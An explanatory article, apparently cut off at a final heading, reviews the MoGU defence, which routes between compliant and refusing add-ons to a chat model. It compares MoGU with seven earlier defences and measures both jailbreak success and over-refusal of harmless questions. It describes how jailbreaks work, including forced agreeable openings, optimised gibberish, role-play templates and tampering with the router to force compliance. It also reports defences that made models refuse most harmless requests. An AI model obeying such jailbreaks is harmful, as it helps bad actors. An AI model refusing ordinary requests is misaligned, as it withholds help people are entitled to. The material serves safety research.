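# MoGU: routing between a compliant and a refusing variant of a language model

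## The problem: defences that make a model refuse too much

MoGU (Mixing of Glad and Unwilling Responders) is a method for making a chat model refuse harmful requests without also making it refuse harmless ones. Du, Zhao and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology and Du Xiaoman Financial introduced it in *MoGU* (NeurIPS 2024). They train two small add-ons to a language model, a Glad responder that complies with every request and an Unwilling responder that refuses every request. Small components inside the model, called routers, then set how much each responder contributes to the first few words of an answer.

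Companies that release chat models usually train them to answer ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones. In an example from Du and colleagues, the model should give a tutorial on making pizza but refuse to give one on making a bomb. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model answer a dangerous request anyway. One of the simplest kinds ends the request with an instruction to start the answer with "Absolutely! Here's". This works because a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and an answer that starts agreeably tends to continue that way. Other jailbreaks put the request inside a role-play or append a string of near-gibberish found by an optimisation program.

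Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, in which a model refuses a harmless request. In an example from Du and colleagues, someone asks Vicuna, an open chat model, why turkeys became the food of Thanksgiving. Vicuna starts to explain the history of the holiday when it has no defence, but with one of the defences described below, it apologises and calls the topic not "relevant or appropriate". A model that refused everything would pass any safety test, so a good safety score means little without a count of the harmless requests the model refuses.

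### Seven earlier defences

Du and colleagues compare MoGU with seven defences, which are applied at different points between a model's training and the delivery of its answer.

The earliest defences act during training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on sample requests paired with the answers it should give, including refusals of harmful requests. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) warn in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that training only on harmful prompts and refusals soon produces a model that refuses everything. When they drew one in five prompts from a harmful set and the rest from ordinary data, the model stayed usable, but an optimised jailbreak still succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time.

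An input classifier checks the request before it reaches the model. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built one by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small text-processing model, on prompts labelled safe or harmful. Self-examination checks the model's answer instead. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) proposed using a second instance of a model to classify the answer as harmful or harmless. In Du and colleagues' comparison, if either check flags harm, a stock apology replaces the answer.

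Three more defences change the prompt. Retokenization splits the prompt's tokens into smaller ones, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing", on the theory that an optimised jailbreak depends on an exact sequence of tokens. Self-reminders surround the request with instructions to be responsible and avoid harmful content. In-context defence (ICD), from *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and Wang, 2023), puts a few harmful requests and their refusals before the user's request, as examples for the model to follow.

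*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) intervenes while the model generates its response. Xu and colleagues noticed that even when a jailbreak succeeds, openings such as "Sorry" remain among the model's more probable first tokens. They therefore fine-tune a copy of the model on refusals of 36 harmful queries and use it to raise the probability of refusal tokens in the first two positions of the response. The original model generates the rest alone.

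### Why harmless requests suffer

SafeDecoding's arithmetic shows how a push towards refusal can spill over. Let p be the probability that the original model gives a candidate token, and q the probability that the safety-tuned copy gives it. The token's new score is

p + α(q − p)

and the scores are then rescaled to sum to one. Xu and colleagues set α to 3 for every request. At that value the formula equals 3q − 2p, so the result goes well beyond the safety-tuned copy instead of landing somewhere between the two models.

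In an invented example, the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 90 per cent and "Sorry" 5 per cent on a harmless request, while the tuned copy gives them 65 and 30 per cent. Both models favour "Sure", but the formula scores "Sure" at 0.15 and "Sorry" at 0.80, so the answer will probably open with an apology.

Xu and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because on a harmless request both models should favour a helpful opening. Their appendix gives reason to doubt this of the tuned copy, which tended to refuse harmless prompts too when used alone. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following marked out of ten, fell from 6.70 to 3.46 with the tuned copy alone. Under the full SafeDecoding procedure the score was 6.63, which Xu and colleagues call a negligible loss. Du and colleagues, working from the same published code, instead found a steep rise in refusals, and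 they do not explain the disagreement.

The follow-up paper *MoGU V2* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) objects that SafeDecoding relies on a fixed setting and lacks "dynamic perception" of the request. This is slightly unfair, because the gap between q and p changes from request to request, so the adjustment does depend on what the user asked even though α is fixed. But the tuned copy's preferences always get the same weight, and if that copy refuses too readily, the formula magnifies that tendency.

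Self-reminders and ICD add the same text to every prompt, whether it asks about pizza or a bomb. How much harm this does seems to depend on the underlying model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ICD left Vicuna's MT-Bench score about the same but lowered the score of Llama 2, a more cautious model from Meta, from 6.38 to 3.96.

Unlike the other defences, retokenization doesn't push the model towards refusal, but it lowers the quality of the answers. It can also make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Jain and colleagues found that Vicuna complied with 6 per cent of plain harmful requests when they were tokenized normally and 11 per cent when their tokens were broken up.

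A classifier doesn't push the model towards refusal on every request, because it only affects the requests it flags. But it gives each request a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off between "safe" and "harmful". Two requests with nearly the same score can fall on either side of the cut-off, so the model answers one in full and refuses the other. Moving the cut-off to refuse fewer harmless requests also lets more harmful ones through, and vice versa. Some requests can't be labelled correctly from their wording at all. For example, a program's owner and an attacker may use the same words to ask for its security holes.

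This may not show up in results on easy prompts. Kumar and colleagues report that their procedure, which checks each prompt both whole and with some tokens removed, passed 98 per cent of safe prompts. But in Du and colleagues' tests, an input classifier of this type raised the refusal rate on all three models for which they report it.

Self-examination can also mistake harmless answers for harmful ones. When Phute and colleagues had Llama 2 judge its own answers, with the question about harm placed before the text, it flagged 42 per cent of the harmless ones, including an answer to "Steps to open a spreadsheet". Placing the question after the text cut the figure to 9 per cent. A yes-or-no judgement that depends this much on the order of the prompt is a poor basis for refusal.

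### The parts that MoGU uses

MoGU works inside the model and adjusts how strongly it pushes towards refusal based on the request. It relies on four existing techniques.

A language model is a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that represents the token in its context. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32 layers, and each vector holds 4,096 numbers. Over successive layers, the vectors come to carry information about the whole request so far, and the model computes its next token from the last token's vector at the final layer.

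Each layer contains an attention block, where information passes between tokens. The block derives query, key and value vectors from each hidden state, uses them to work out how much each token should draw on the others, and sends the result through a final linear map, the output projection. MoGU attaches its responders to this map. In *MoGU V2*, Du and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that the output projection is a standalone linear layer, while the query, key and value maps are entangled in the attention calculation. This is a reason of convenience, and the original paper concedes that nobody had established which linear layers matter most for safety and that other layers might work as well or better.

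LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training two small matrices beside them. If the frozen weights W turn an input h into hW, the adapted layer gives hW + hAB, where A reduces h to a short vector and B expands it again. In MoGU the short vector has 8 numbers, so A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, roughly 0.4 per cent of the 16.8 million or so in the output projection of a Llama 2 layer (the percentage is calculated from the paper's dimensions, not reported in it). Because the original weights don't change, one model can have two sets of LoRA matrices that produce opposite behaviours.

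A mixture-of-experts model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that weights their outputs based on the input. The experts normally develop their specialities during training. MoGU has only two experts, and their roles are fixed in advance, with one complying and the other refusing.

### Harmful requests look different inside the model

A router can only do this job if the hidden states contain information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and they appear to. In the conference slides for *MoGU*, Du motivates the method with the finding that a simple classifier, trained on vectors from a model's last layer, separates the two with nearly 100 per cent accuracy.

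The slides cite *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which tested the idea on five families of open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues trained two deliberately weak classifiers, a linear one and a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons, on the hidden state of each prompt's last token at every layer. Accuracy was close to guessing before the first layer and passed 95 per cent within a few layers. The classifiers did about as well on models that had never had safety training as on those that had, so Zhou and colleagues infer that the distinction comes from the original training on text.

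By the sixth layer of the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the linear classifier could also recognise jailbreaks, telling ordinary, harmful and jailbreak prompts apart 99 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a jailbreak leaves the early distinction intact but disrupts a later step, in the middle layers, that normally turns it into a refusal. If so, the information a defence needs is present even during a successful attack, but it isn't dependably connected to the model's behaviour. Du's slides describe MoGU as an attempt to train that connection.

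The classifier may have reached 99 per cent partly by recognising the style of the source, because the harmful prompts came from published benchmarks, whereas GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones. The near-chance result before the first layer doesn't rule this out, because in a chat format every prompt ends with the same token, which gives the classifier nothing to tell prompts apart at that point. Zhou and colleagues' paper supports MoGU's design but cannot have inspired it, because it appeared in June 2024, a month after Du and colleagues had posted the first version of MoGU. That first version instead cites the success of mixture-of-experts models and the errors of input classifiers.

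If hidden states separate the two kinds of request so cleanly, a yes-or-no gate on those states, refusing whatever it flags, might work just as well as blending on clear cases. The argument for blending is that in doubtful cases the router can give both responders some weight, and later layers can determine the response. The answer still has to begin with one word or another, so blending softens the cut-off but doesn't remove it.

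### Blending in one model, or switching between two

Routing can also happen between whole models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers, separate and smaller AI systems that monitor for certain requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when the classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

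The cut-off problem applies to the classifiers too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means the company deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards that June, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier and accepted that it would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests.

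In this arrangement one model or the other writes the whole reply, and the operator knows which. In MoGU, both responders run on the same frozen weights, and their outputs are added together in proportions that can differ at every layer and every token. This takes far fewer resources than keeping a second model, but it requires access to the model's internals, and there is no single point at which to notify the user. A harmless question that trips Fable 5's classifiers can still get a good answer from Opus 4.8, whereas one that MoGU's routers misjudge may be refused, because the alternative to the Glad responder is a refusal.

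## How MoGU trains and mixes the two responders

Du and colleagues build MoGU in two stages. They first train the Glad and Unwilling responders as separate sets of LoRA matrices on the original chat model. Then they freeze all of these weights and train the routers that mix the two responders.

### The training data

Both stages use the same 600 instructions. Half are harmless and come from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. The other 300 are harmful and come from AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 such requests. Du and colleagues keep the remaining 220 for testing. Every instruction has two answers, one that complies and one that refuses. For "Name the five members of the UN Security Council", the compliant answer begins to list the permanent members, while the refusal apologises and declines to name them.

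Du and colleagues mostly keep the base model's answer when it complies with a harmless instruction or refuses a harmful one. They search for stock refusal phrases to find harmless instructions that it refused and harmful ones that it obeyed, and GPT-4 writes replacements for those answers. GPT-4 also writes all the refusals of harmless instructions. The compliant answers to harmful instructions come from AdvBench.

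Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *MoGU V2* that they keep only the first sentence of each training answer. A compliant answer to a harmful request can therefore promise the harmful text without containing any of it. The responders learn how to begin an answer but almost nothing about how to continue it. The training prompts also include no jailbreaks, so any resistance MoGU has to them must carry over from training on plainly worded requests.

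### Training the responders

The Glad responder learns only from harmful instructions with compliant answers, and the Unwilling responder only from harmless instructions with refusals. Du and colleagues treat these as the extreme cases, reasoning that a model willing to help with harmful requests should also help with harmless ones. The Glad responder never trains on harmless requests, so its good behaviour on them comes from the base model.

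The usual way to train on such pairs is to minimise cross-entropy, a measure of how improbable the model finds a given answer. It is zero if the model is certain of every token and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Du and colleagues instead divide the cross-entropy of the answer they want by the cross-entropy of the one they don't want, and average the result over the instructions:

Glad loss = CE(compliant answer) / CE(refusal)

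Unwilling loss = CE(refusal) / CE(compliant answer)

This ratio can fall without the desired answer becoming more likely. In a hypothetical example, the compliant answer has a cross-entropy of 1 and the refusal has 2, so the Glad loss is 0.5. If training raises the refusal's cross-entropy to 4 and leaves the compliant answer's at 1, the loss halves to 0.25 because the refusal has become less likely, even though the compliant answer is no more likely than before.

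The effect is strongest at the start of training. A safe chat model already tends to refuse harmful requests, so suppose the refusal starts at 0.2 and the compliant answer at 3, which gives a loss of 15. Lowering the compliant answer's figure by 0.1 reduces the loss to 14.5, while raising the refusal's figure by 0.1 reduces it to 10. So at first the formula mainly rewards unlearning the refusal. Once the refusal becomes less likely than the compliant answer, the formula mainly rewards learning to comply, which probably limits the damage from the loophole.

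### Training the routers

At each layer, the router reads the vector h that is about to enter the output projection and sets two weights for every token, w_glad and w_unwill. It has two halves with the same structure, one for each weight. Each half computes

w = σ((hUV + b₁)W + b₂)

In Llama 2, the matrix U reduces the 4,096 numbers in h to 512, V expands them back to 4,096, and W (not the frozen weights in the LoRA formula) reduces them to one. b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the result into a weight between 0 and 1.

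The router's loss has two parts. One is the cross-entropy of the answer that the whole model should give, which is compliant for a harmless instruction and a refusal for a harmful one. The other, the L1 term, acts on the weights directly. For each token it charges

|1 − w_glad| + |w_unwill| for a harmless instruction

|w_glad| + |1 − w_unwill| for a harmful instruction

Du and colleagues multiply the L1 term by 2 (the setting they call λ) and add it to the cross-entropy.

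MoGU illustrates the router with an example in which the pizza request gets weights of 0.6 for the Glad responder and 0.4 for the Unwilling one, and the bomb request gets the reverse. For the pizza request, the L1 term would still be 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 per token, or 1.6 after doubling. The term is zero only when the weights are exactly 1 and 0.

It even favours all-or-nothing weights when the router has good reason to be unsure. Suppose the router can't distinguish between certain hidden states, 60 per cent of which come from harmless instructions. The average charge on w_glad is then

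0.6(1 − w_glad) + 0.4w_glad = 0.6 − 0.2w_glad

which is lowest when w_glad is 1. A squared penalty would have been lowest at 0.6. This is awkward for the argument that MoGU improves on a yes-or-no classifier by blending the responders in doubtful cases, because the L1 term trains the router to decide one way or the other. Any blending has to come from the cross-entropy part of the loss, or from training that stops short of the L1 term's target.

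The routers do at least learn to favor the appropriate responder. In all three models Du and colleagues examined, the Unwilling responder got more weight on average across 350 jailbreak prompts, and the Glad responder got more across 800 harmless questions.

### What the mixture contains

The frozen output projection turns h into the base model's own output, o. The Glad responder adds its LoRA change, g, and the Unwilling responder adds its own change, r. MoGU multiplies the two results by their weights and adds them together, which can be rearranged as follows:

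w_glad(o + g) + w_unwill(o + r) = (w_glad + w_unwill)o + w_glad g + w_unwill r

For example, if o is 2, g is 0.5 and r is −1 at one position in the vector, the Glad responder's output there is 2.5 and the Unwilling responder's is 1. The pizza weights give 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.9, and the bomb weights give 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6. Both pairs of weights sum to 1, so both results include the base output o at full strength and differ only in how much of g and r they add.

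The two weights come from separate sigmoids, so they need not sum to 1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.8 would multiply the base output by 1.7, and weights of 0.2 and 0.1 would multiply it by 0.3. The router can therefore scale the whole attention block's output as well as choose between the responders. The L1 term discourages this, since its targets sum to 1. Using w for one responder and 1 − w for the other would prevent it and halve the router's size.

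The rearranged formula also shows that MoGU relies on the Glad responder, rather than the base model, when a request looks harmless. If the weights are 1 and 0, the output is o + g, which is the Glad responder's output. This could help with harmless requests that the base model tends to refuse. But if the router mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, a component trained to comply generates the opening of the response, and the response may be less safe than the base model's.

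### The router could be much smaller

The router formula contains nothing but multiplication and addition until the final sigmoid. Multiplying out the brackets gives

(hUV + b₁)W + b₂ = h(UVW) + (b₁W + b₂)

The product UVW is a single column of 4,096 numbers, and b₁W + b₂ is one number. Each half of the router therefore takes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, adds a constant and applies a sigmoid. This is logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is. For Llama 2, each half has about 4.2 million parameters during training, but 4,097 would be enough to store the result. (This argument and the savings calculated from it are not in Du and colleagues' paper.)

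The routers account for nearly all of MoGU's size. Du and colleagues count 273,678,336 added parameters for Llama 2, or 3.91 per cent of the model, and about 98 per cent of these are in the U and V matrices. The LoRA matrices of both responders, across all 32 layers, come to only 4.2 million. With the routers collapsed, the total would be about 4.5 million. (*MoGU V2* gives 272.89 million for the original design, because its formula counts the smaller router terms differently.)

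The collapse also makes one of Du and colleagues' experiments harder to interpret. They tried widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 for the middle of the router and found that 512 gave the best defence on all three models. But according to their formula, a router of any of these widths can represent the same functions. The differences must therefore come from chance or from the effect of width on training, since gradient descent adjusts three multiplied matrices differently from a single vector.

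All this applies to the formula as published. *MoGU V2* calls the router a multi-layer perceptron, a network that normally has a non-linear function between its layers, but prints the same formula without one. The model card for *mogu safer falcon 7B*, one of the released models, offers the trained parameters and a "simple version" of the inference code. If that code applies a non-linear function between the matrices, the collapse doesn't occur in the implementation.

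A router this simple may still be good enough, since Zhou and colleagues separated harmful from harmless prompts using linear classifiers of the same form.

### The first five tokens

MoGU generates only the first five tokens of an answer, roughly enough for "I'm sorry, but", and the base model writes the rest. Du and colleagues limit it this way because the opening largely determines whether the whole answer is harmless, and because the added parameters slow the model down. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which uses MoGU as a baseline, credits the short intervention with keeping the answers fluent. Speed would be a much weaker reason for the limit if the routers had collapsed, but running MoGU for longer would still take the responders beyond the single sentences they trained on.

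Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) provide good evidence in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the opening of an answer affects what follows. They gave 330 harmful requests to a version of Llama 2 that had no safety training, and 69 per cent of its answers were harmful. When they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model finish it, the figure fell to 2 per cent. An apology followed by instructions is rare in ordinary writing, so even a model without safety training tends to continue the refusal.

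The same experiments show the weakness of relying on the opening. Safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, and when Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, safety-trained models continued it more than half the time. MoGU also concentrates its protection on the first few tokens. If the first five are neutral, perhaps because the answer begins by restating the question, the base model handles the harmful part alone. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, found that a short harmful passage inserted later can redirect an answer even after a long refusal. Over-refusal can also remain, because a cautious base model may follow a willing opening with an apology.

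How the base model takes over could matter too. Language models normally store the key and value vectors of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If the base model reuses the vectors that MoGU computed, the responders still have some influence on the rest of the answer through those vectors. If it recomputes the vectors for the prompt and the five new tokens, the responders affect the rest only through the five tokens, and the prompt has to be processed twice. Du and colleagues' description fits either version.

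Other researchers have tried to extend the protection further into the answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. When given five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced a harmful result 42 per cent of the time before this training and 3 per cent afterwards. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. These methods could complement MoGU by strengthening the base model, which writes most of the answer.

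### A component trained to comply

Every installation of MoGU includes the Glad responder, so anyone with access to the model's files could set that responder's weight to 1 and the other's to 0 in every layer. The result would be a model trained to agree to harmful requests. Du and colleagues mention misuse by hackers in their discussion of social impact, but not this possibility.

For openly released models the added danger is probably small, because removing their safety training is already easy. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 88 per cent after six training steps. A company that keeps its model private has more reason to worry, since a bug in the routers could have the same effect as deliberate tampering.

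### Which parts of the training matter

Du and colleagues tested two parts of the method by removing each in turn. In one version they replaced the ratio loss with ordinary cross-entropy, and in the other they dropped the L1 term. They report the attack success rate, the share of answers to harmful prompts that contain none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, so lower is safer. The table averages this rate over two sets of plain harmful requests and five sets of jailbreaks for Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The no-defence row is calculated from Du and colleagues' separate results.

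| Version | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.14% | 38.86% | 61.77% |
| Full MoGU | 0.29% | 2.36% | 10.49% |
| Without the ratio loss | 1.50% | 9.64% | 10.13% |
| Without the L1 term | 4.49% | 33.36% | 23.10% |

The ratio loss helps on Vicuna but hardly changes Falcon's average. Three of the jailbreak sets have only 50 prompts each, so a few answers can noticeably change a result. Du and colleagues don't report how often the reduced versions refuse harmless questions, so it is unclear whether either part of the training makes over-refusal worse.

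The L1 term matters far more. Without it, Vicuna is only slightly safer than with no defence, so most of the benefit on this model depends on the part of the loss that trains the router to behave like a yes-or-no classifier.

The likely reason is that a model that already behaves well on the training instructions has little to learn from the cross-entropy part of the loss. Undefended, Llama 2 and Vicuna refuse nearly all plain AdvBench requests, and they generated many of the target answers themselves. The router can therefore do well on the training instructions without learning to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and then fail on jailbreak prompts. Falcon's results fit this explanation. Undefended, it fails to refuse 56 per cent of the AdvBench test requests, so it has more to learn from the cross-entropy part, and it keeps most of its improvement without the L1 term.

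On Llama 2, removing the L1 term left the model less safe than having no defence. In one set of 100 role-play jailbreaks, 14 per cent succeeded against this version of MoGU, compared with none against the undefended model. Badly trained routers could cause this by sometimes letting the Glad responder write the opening.

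## What the original tests found about safety and refusals

Du and colleagues tested MoGU on five open chat models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters. They compared it with the seven earlier defences on Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon, but only with the undefended model on Dolphin, which had not undergone a safety review, and Baichuan2, which has a different architecture from the others.

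### The test prompts

The plainly worded harmful requests came from two sources. Du and colleagues used the 220 AdvBench requests that they had kept out of training, and added 200 from Just-Eval, a general test set for chat models. They also used five kinds of jailbreak:

| Jailbreak | How it disguises the request | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds a string of near-gibberish found by gradient search | 50 |
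| AutoDAN | Adds fluent text developed by a genetic algorithm | 50 |
| PAIR | One language model keeps rewriting the request to get past another | 50 |
| SAP30 | Asks the model to play a villain, such as a business owner planning insurance fraud | 100 |
| Compobj | Tells the model to start with "Absolutely! Here's" | 100 |

SAP30 and Compobj each apply one fixed template to 100 requests, so their 200 prompts test only two attacks. Du and colleagues report no tests of attacks adapted to the defended models.

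To measure over-refusal, they asked 800 harmless Just-Eval questions, such as which famous actors started their careers on Broadway.

### Four measures that don't always agree

Two of the measures apply to harmful prompts. For the harmfulness score, GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The attack success rate uses a list of about 30 refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI".

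The other two measures apply to harmless questions. The usability score averages GPT-4's ratings, again from 1 to 5, for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The refusal rate is the share of answers that contain one of ten refusal phrases.

Matching phrases takes little computation, but it can mislead badly because a nonsensical answer counts as a successful attack if it contains no apology. When Du and colleagues used retokenization to defend Falcon against AutoDAN, the attack success rate was 84 per cent, higher than with no defence. But the average harmfulness score was only 1.30. That means at most 7.5 per cent of the answers can have scored 5 (this and the similar limits below are calculated from the published averages), so most of the "successes" were probably useless to an attacker.

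A harmful answer can also count as a refusal if it mentions in passing that something is illegal, because the list includes "illegal" and "As an". AutoDAN succeeded 32 per cent of the time against undefended Vicuna, yet the answers had an average harmfulness score of 4.74. At most 6.5 per cent of them can have scored 1, so at least 61 per cent of all the answers counted as refusals even though the judge found some harm in them.

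The refusal rate has the same weakness. One of its ten phrases is "I do not", which could appear in a helpful answer, while a refusal in unusual words would match none of them. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a study of models that generate text by gradually removing noise, reports that different methods of detecting refusals gave different rates for the same answers. It warns that a drop in stock refusal openings can overstate the drop in actual refusals.

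For these reasons the harmfulness score is usually the better guide to safety, though it relies on GPT-4's judgement.

### Results against jailbreaks

The table shows the average harmfulness score over the five kinds of jailbreak, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Defence | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 (2.8%) | 4.67 (46.6%) | 3.70 (70.6%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.19 (3.6%) | 3.59 (35.4%) | 1.56 (21.2%) |
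| Input classifier | 1.05 (1.2%) | 2.59 (16.2%) | 2.05 (28.8%) |
| Self-examination | 1.05 (1.2%) | 1.27 (5.6%) | 3.02 (54.0%) |
| Retokenization | 1.06 (2.0%) | 1.41 (13.8%) | 2.41 (68.2%) |
| Self-reminders | 1.09 (2.2%) | 3.56 (28.6%) | 2.31 (44.8%) |
| ICD | 1.00 (0.0%) | 4.39 (37.6%) | 1.09 (2.4%) |
| SafeDecoding | 1.03 (0.8%) | 1.44 (16.0%) | 1.01 (1.0%) |
| MoGU | 1.03 (0.4%) | 1.25 (3.2%) | 1.33 (11.0%) |

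(Du and colleagues print 0.50 per cent for MoGU on Llama 2, but the five results behind it average 0.40.)

MoGU did best on Vicuna, where it beat every other defence on both measures even though its training data contains no jailbreaks. Self-examination was close behind. On Falcon, MoGU cut the attack success rate from 70.6 to 11.0 per cent, but SafeDecoding cut it to 1.0 per cent and ICD to 2.4 per cent. AutoDAN was the main problem for MoGU on Falcon, where it still succeeded 32 per cent of the time.

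The Llama 2 results provide little evidence about any of the defences because the undefended model left little room for improvement. Only 7 of the 350 jailbreak prompts worked on it, compared with one when MoGU was used.

The samples were also small, so a difference of a few percentage points between two good defences may be due to chance. A defence that stopped all 50 prompts in a set could still have a true failure rate of about 6 per cent. The models' outputs were partly random, so a second run would give somewhat different results, and the tables have no error bars. These problems don't cast doubt on the main finding for Vicuna, where the number of successful prompts fell from 166 to 8 out of 350.

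MoGU's low attack success rates can also miss some harmful answers. On Vicuna, AutoDAN succeeded against MoGU only 8 per cent of the time, but the answers had an average harmfulness score of 1.80, so at least a fifth of them must have scored above 1.

### Results on plainly worded requests

MoGU did less well on undisguised harmful requests. Averaged over both sets of requests and the three main models, its attack success rate was 3.15 per cent, compared with 19.90 per cent for no defence, 1.86 per cent for supervised fine-tuning and 1.42 per cent for SafeDecoding. Du and colleagues fine-tuned the models on MoGU's training data, so a much simpler use of the same data worked better on these requests on average. The responders and routers are more useful against jailbreaks, where fine-tuning alone left Vicuna's attack success rate at 35.4 per cent.

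Nearly all of MoGU's average comes from a single result, Falcon's 17.5 per cent on the Just-Eval requests. The results for all five models suggest why:

| Model | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, MoGU | Just-Eval, no defence | Just-Eval, MoGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna | 5.5% | 0.0% | 33.5% | 0.5% |
| Falcon | 55.9% | 0.9% | 23.5% | 17.5% |
| Dolphin | 90.9% | 2.7% | 93.0% | 65.5% |
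| Baichuan2 | 8.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

On AdvBench, MoGU brought every model's failure rate close to zero. On Just-Eval, it barely helped Falcon and left Dolphin answering about two-thirds of the harmful requests. Baichuan2 got worse, rising from no failures to 15 out of 200. One possible cause is that the routers misclassified some of these requests as harmless and favoured the Glad responder.

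The AdvBench test requests come from the same collection as the harmful training requests and probably resemble them in style. The AdvBench examples that Du and colleagues give are commands, such as one to write a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, while their Just-Eval example is a question about torture techniques. The routers may therefore have learned to recognise AdvBench's style as well as harmfulness in general. Vicuna is an exception, since MoGU protected it almost equally well on both sets.

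The jailbreak tests can't rule this explanation out, because they seem to use AdvBench requests too. The printed examples of SAP30 and Compobj contain the same request about software vulnerabilities. MoGU stopped every SAP30 prompt on all five models, including Dolphin, where 99 per cent had succeeded. A test that wrapped requests from a different source in the same template would have shown how much of this protection carries over to them.

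### Refusals of harmless questions

Du and colleagues measured usability for only four of the defences. Each cell gives the usability score, followed by the refusal rate on the 800 harmless questions.

| Defence | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 (14.00%) | 3.89 (3.63%) | 3.03 (3.13%) |
| Input classifier | 3.66 (20.13%) | 3.66 (10.50%) | 2.90 (10.13%) |
| ICD | 2.17 (92.25%) | 3.85 (2.13%) | 2.77 (16.88%) |
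| SafeDecoding | 3.10 (53.63%) | 2.29 (39.50%) | 1.33 (97.13%) |
| MoGU | 3.87 (16.50%) | 3.68 (2.05%, probably a misprint) | 3.02 (4.88%) |

Counting refusals of harmless questions changes which defence looks best. SafeDecoding stopped nearly every jailbreak on Falcon, but it also made the model refuse 97 per cent of harmless questions, which left it almost useless. ICD had a perfect safety record on Llama 2, but the model refused 92 per cent of harmless questions. On Vicuna, ICD caused no extra refusals but gave little protection.

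With MoGU, Llama 2 refused 20 more of the 800 questions than the base model did, and Falcon refused 14 more. The usability scores hardly changed. Falcon is the best case for MoGU in the original paper, because the two defences that beat MoGU on jailbreaks there both refused far more harmless questions.

The comparison leaves out self-examination, which nearly matched MoGU against jailbreaks on Vicuna and could have been its closest rival there. It also leaves out supervised fine-tuning, although Du and colleagues found in a 2025 paper that fine-tuning left Vicuna's refusal rate almost unchanged.

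### The Vicuna figure is probably wrong

The printed refusal rate for Vicuna with MoGU, 2.05 per cent, can't be a share of 800 answers, because 16 refusals would be 2.00 per cent and 17 would be 2.13 per cent after rounding. The other 14 refusal rates in the same table all correspond to a whole number of answers. If the 2.05 per cent figure were correct, Vicuna would refuse less often with MoGU than without it.

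The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, since 20.50 per cent would be exactly 164 answers, but Du and colleagues don't confirm this in either paper. The 2.05 per cent could instead be a share of a smaller number of answers, such as 16 out of 780, though they don't mention leaving any out. The same figure appears in their May 2024 preprint, so it predates the conference version.

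Later results from Du and colleagues support the higher number. When they reran the original MoGU for the 2025 paper, Vicuna refused 22.88 per cent of 800 harmless questions with MoGU and 5.75 per cent without it. Refusals again rose only slightly on the other two models, from 17.88 to 21.38 per cent on Llama 2 and from 4.50 to 5.50 per cent on Falcon.

The original usability scores are also a reason to doubt that MoGU reduced refusals. MoGU lowered Vicuna's overall score from 3.89 to 3.68 and its helpfulness rating from 4.19 to 3.86. The input classifier caused a similar drop in the overall score while raising refusals to 10.5 per cent. If MoGU did reduce refusals, its lower scores would need a different explanation.

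Du and colleagues claim that refusals under MoGU stay "nearly equivalent" to those of the base models. If the true figure is 20.50 per cent, the claim holds for Llama 2 and Falcon but fails for Vicuna, whose refusals rose more than fivefold, from 29 to 164. Vicuna's refusal rate under MoGU would still be about half its rate under SafeDecoding, but nearly twice its rate under the input classifier, whose errors MoGU was meant to avoid.

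MoGU also gave its best results against jailbreaks on Vicuna. It therefore seems to have caused the most over-refusal on the model where it did the most for safety, which is the trade-off it was supposed to remove.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

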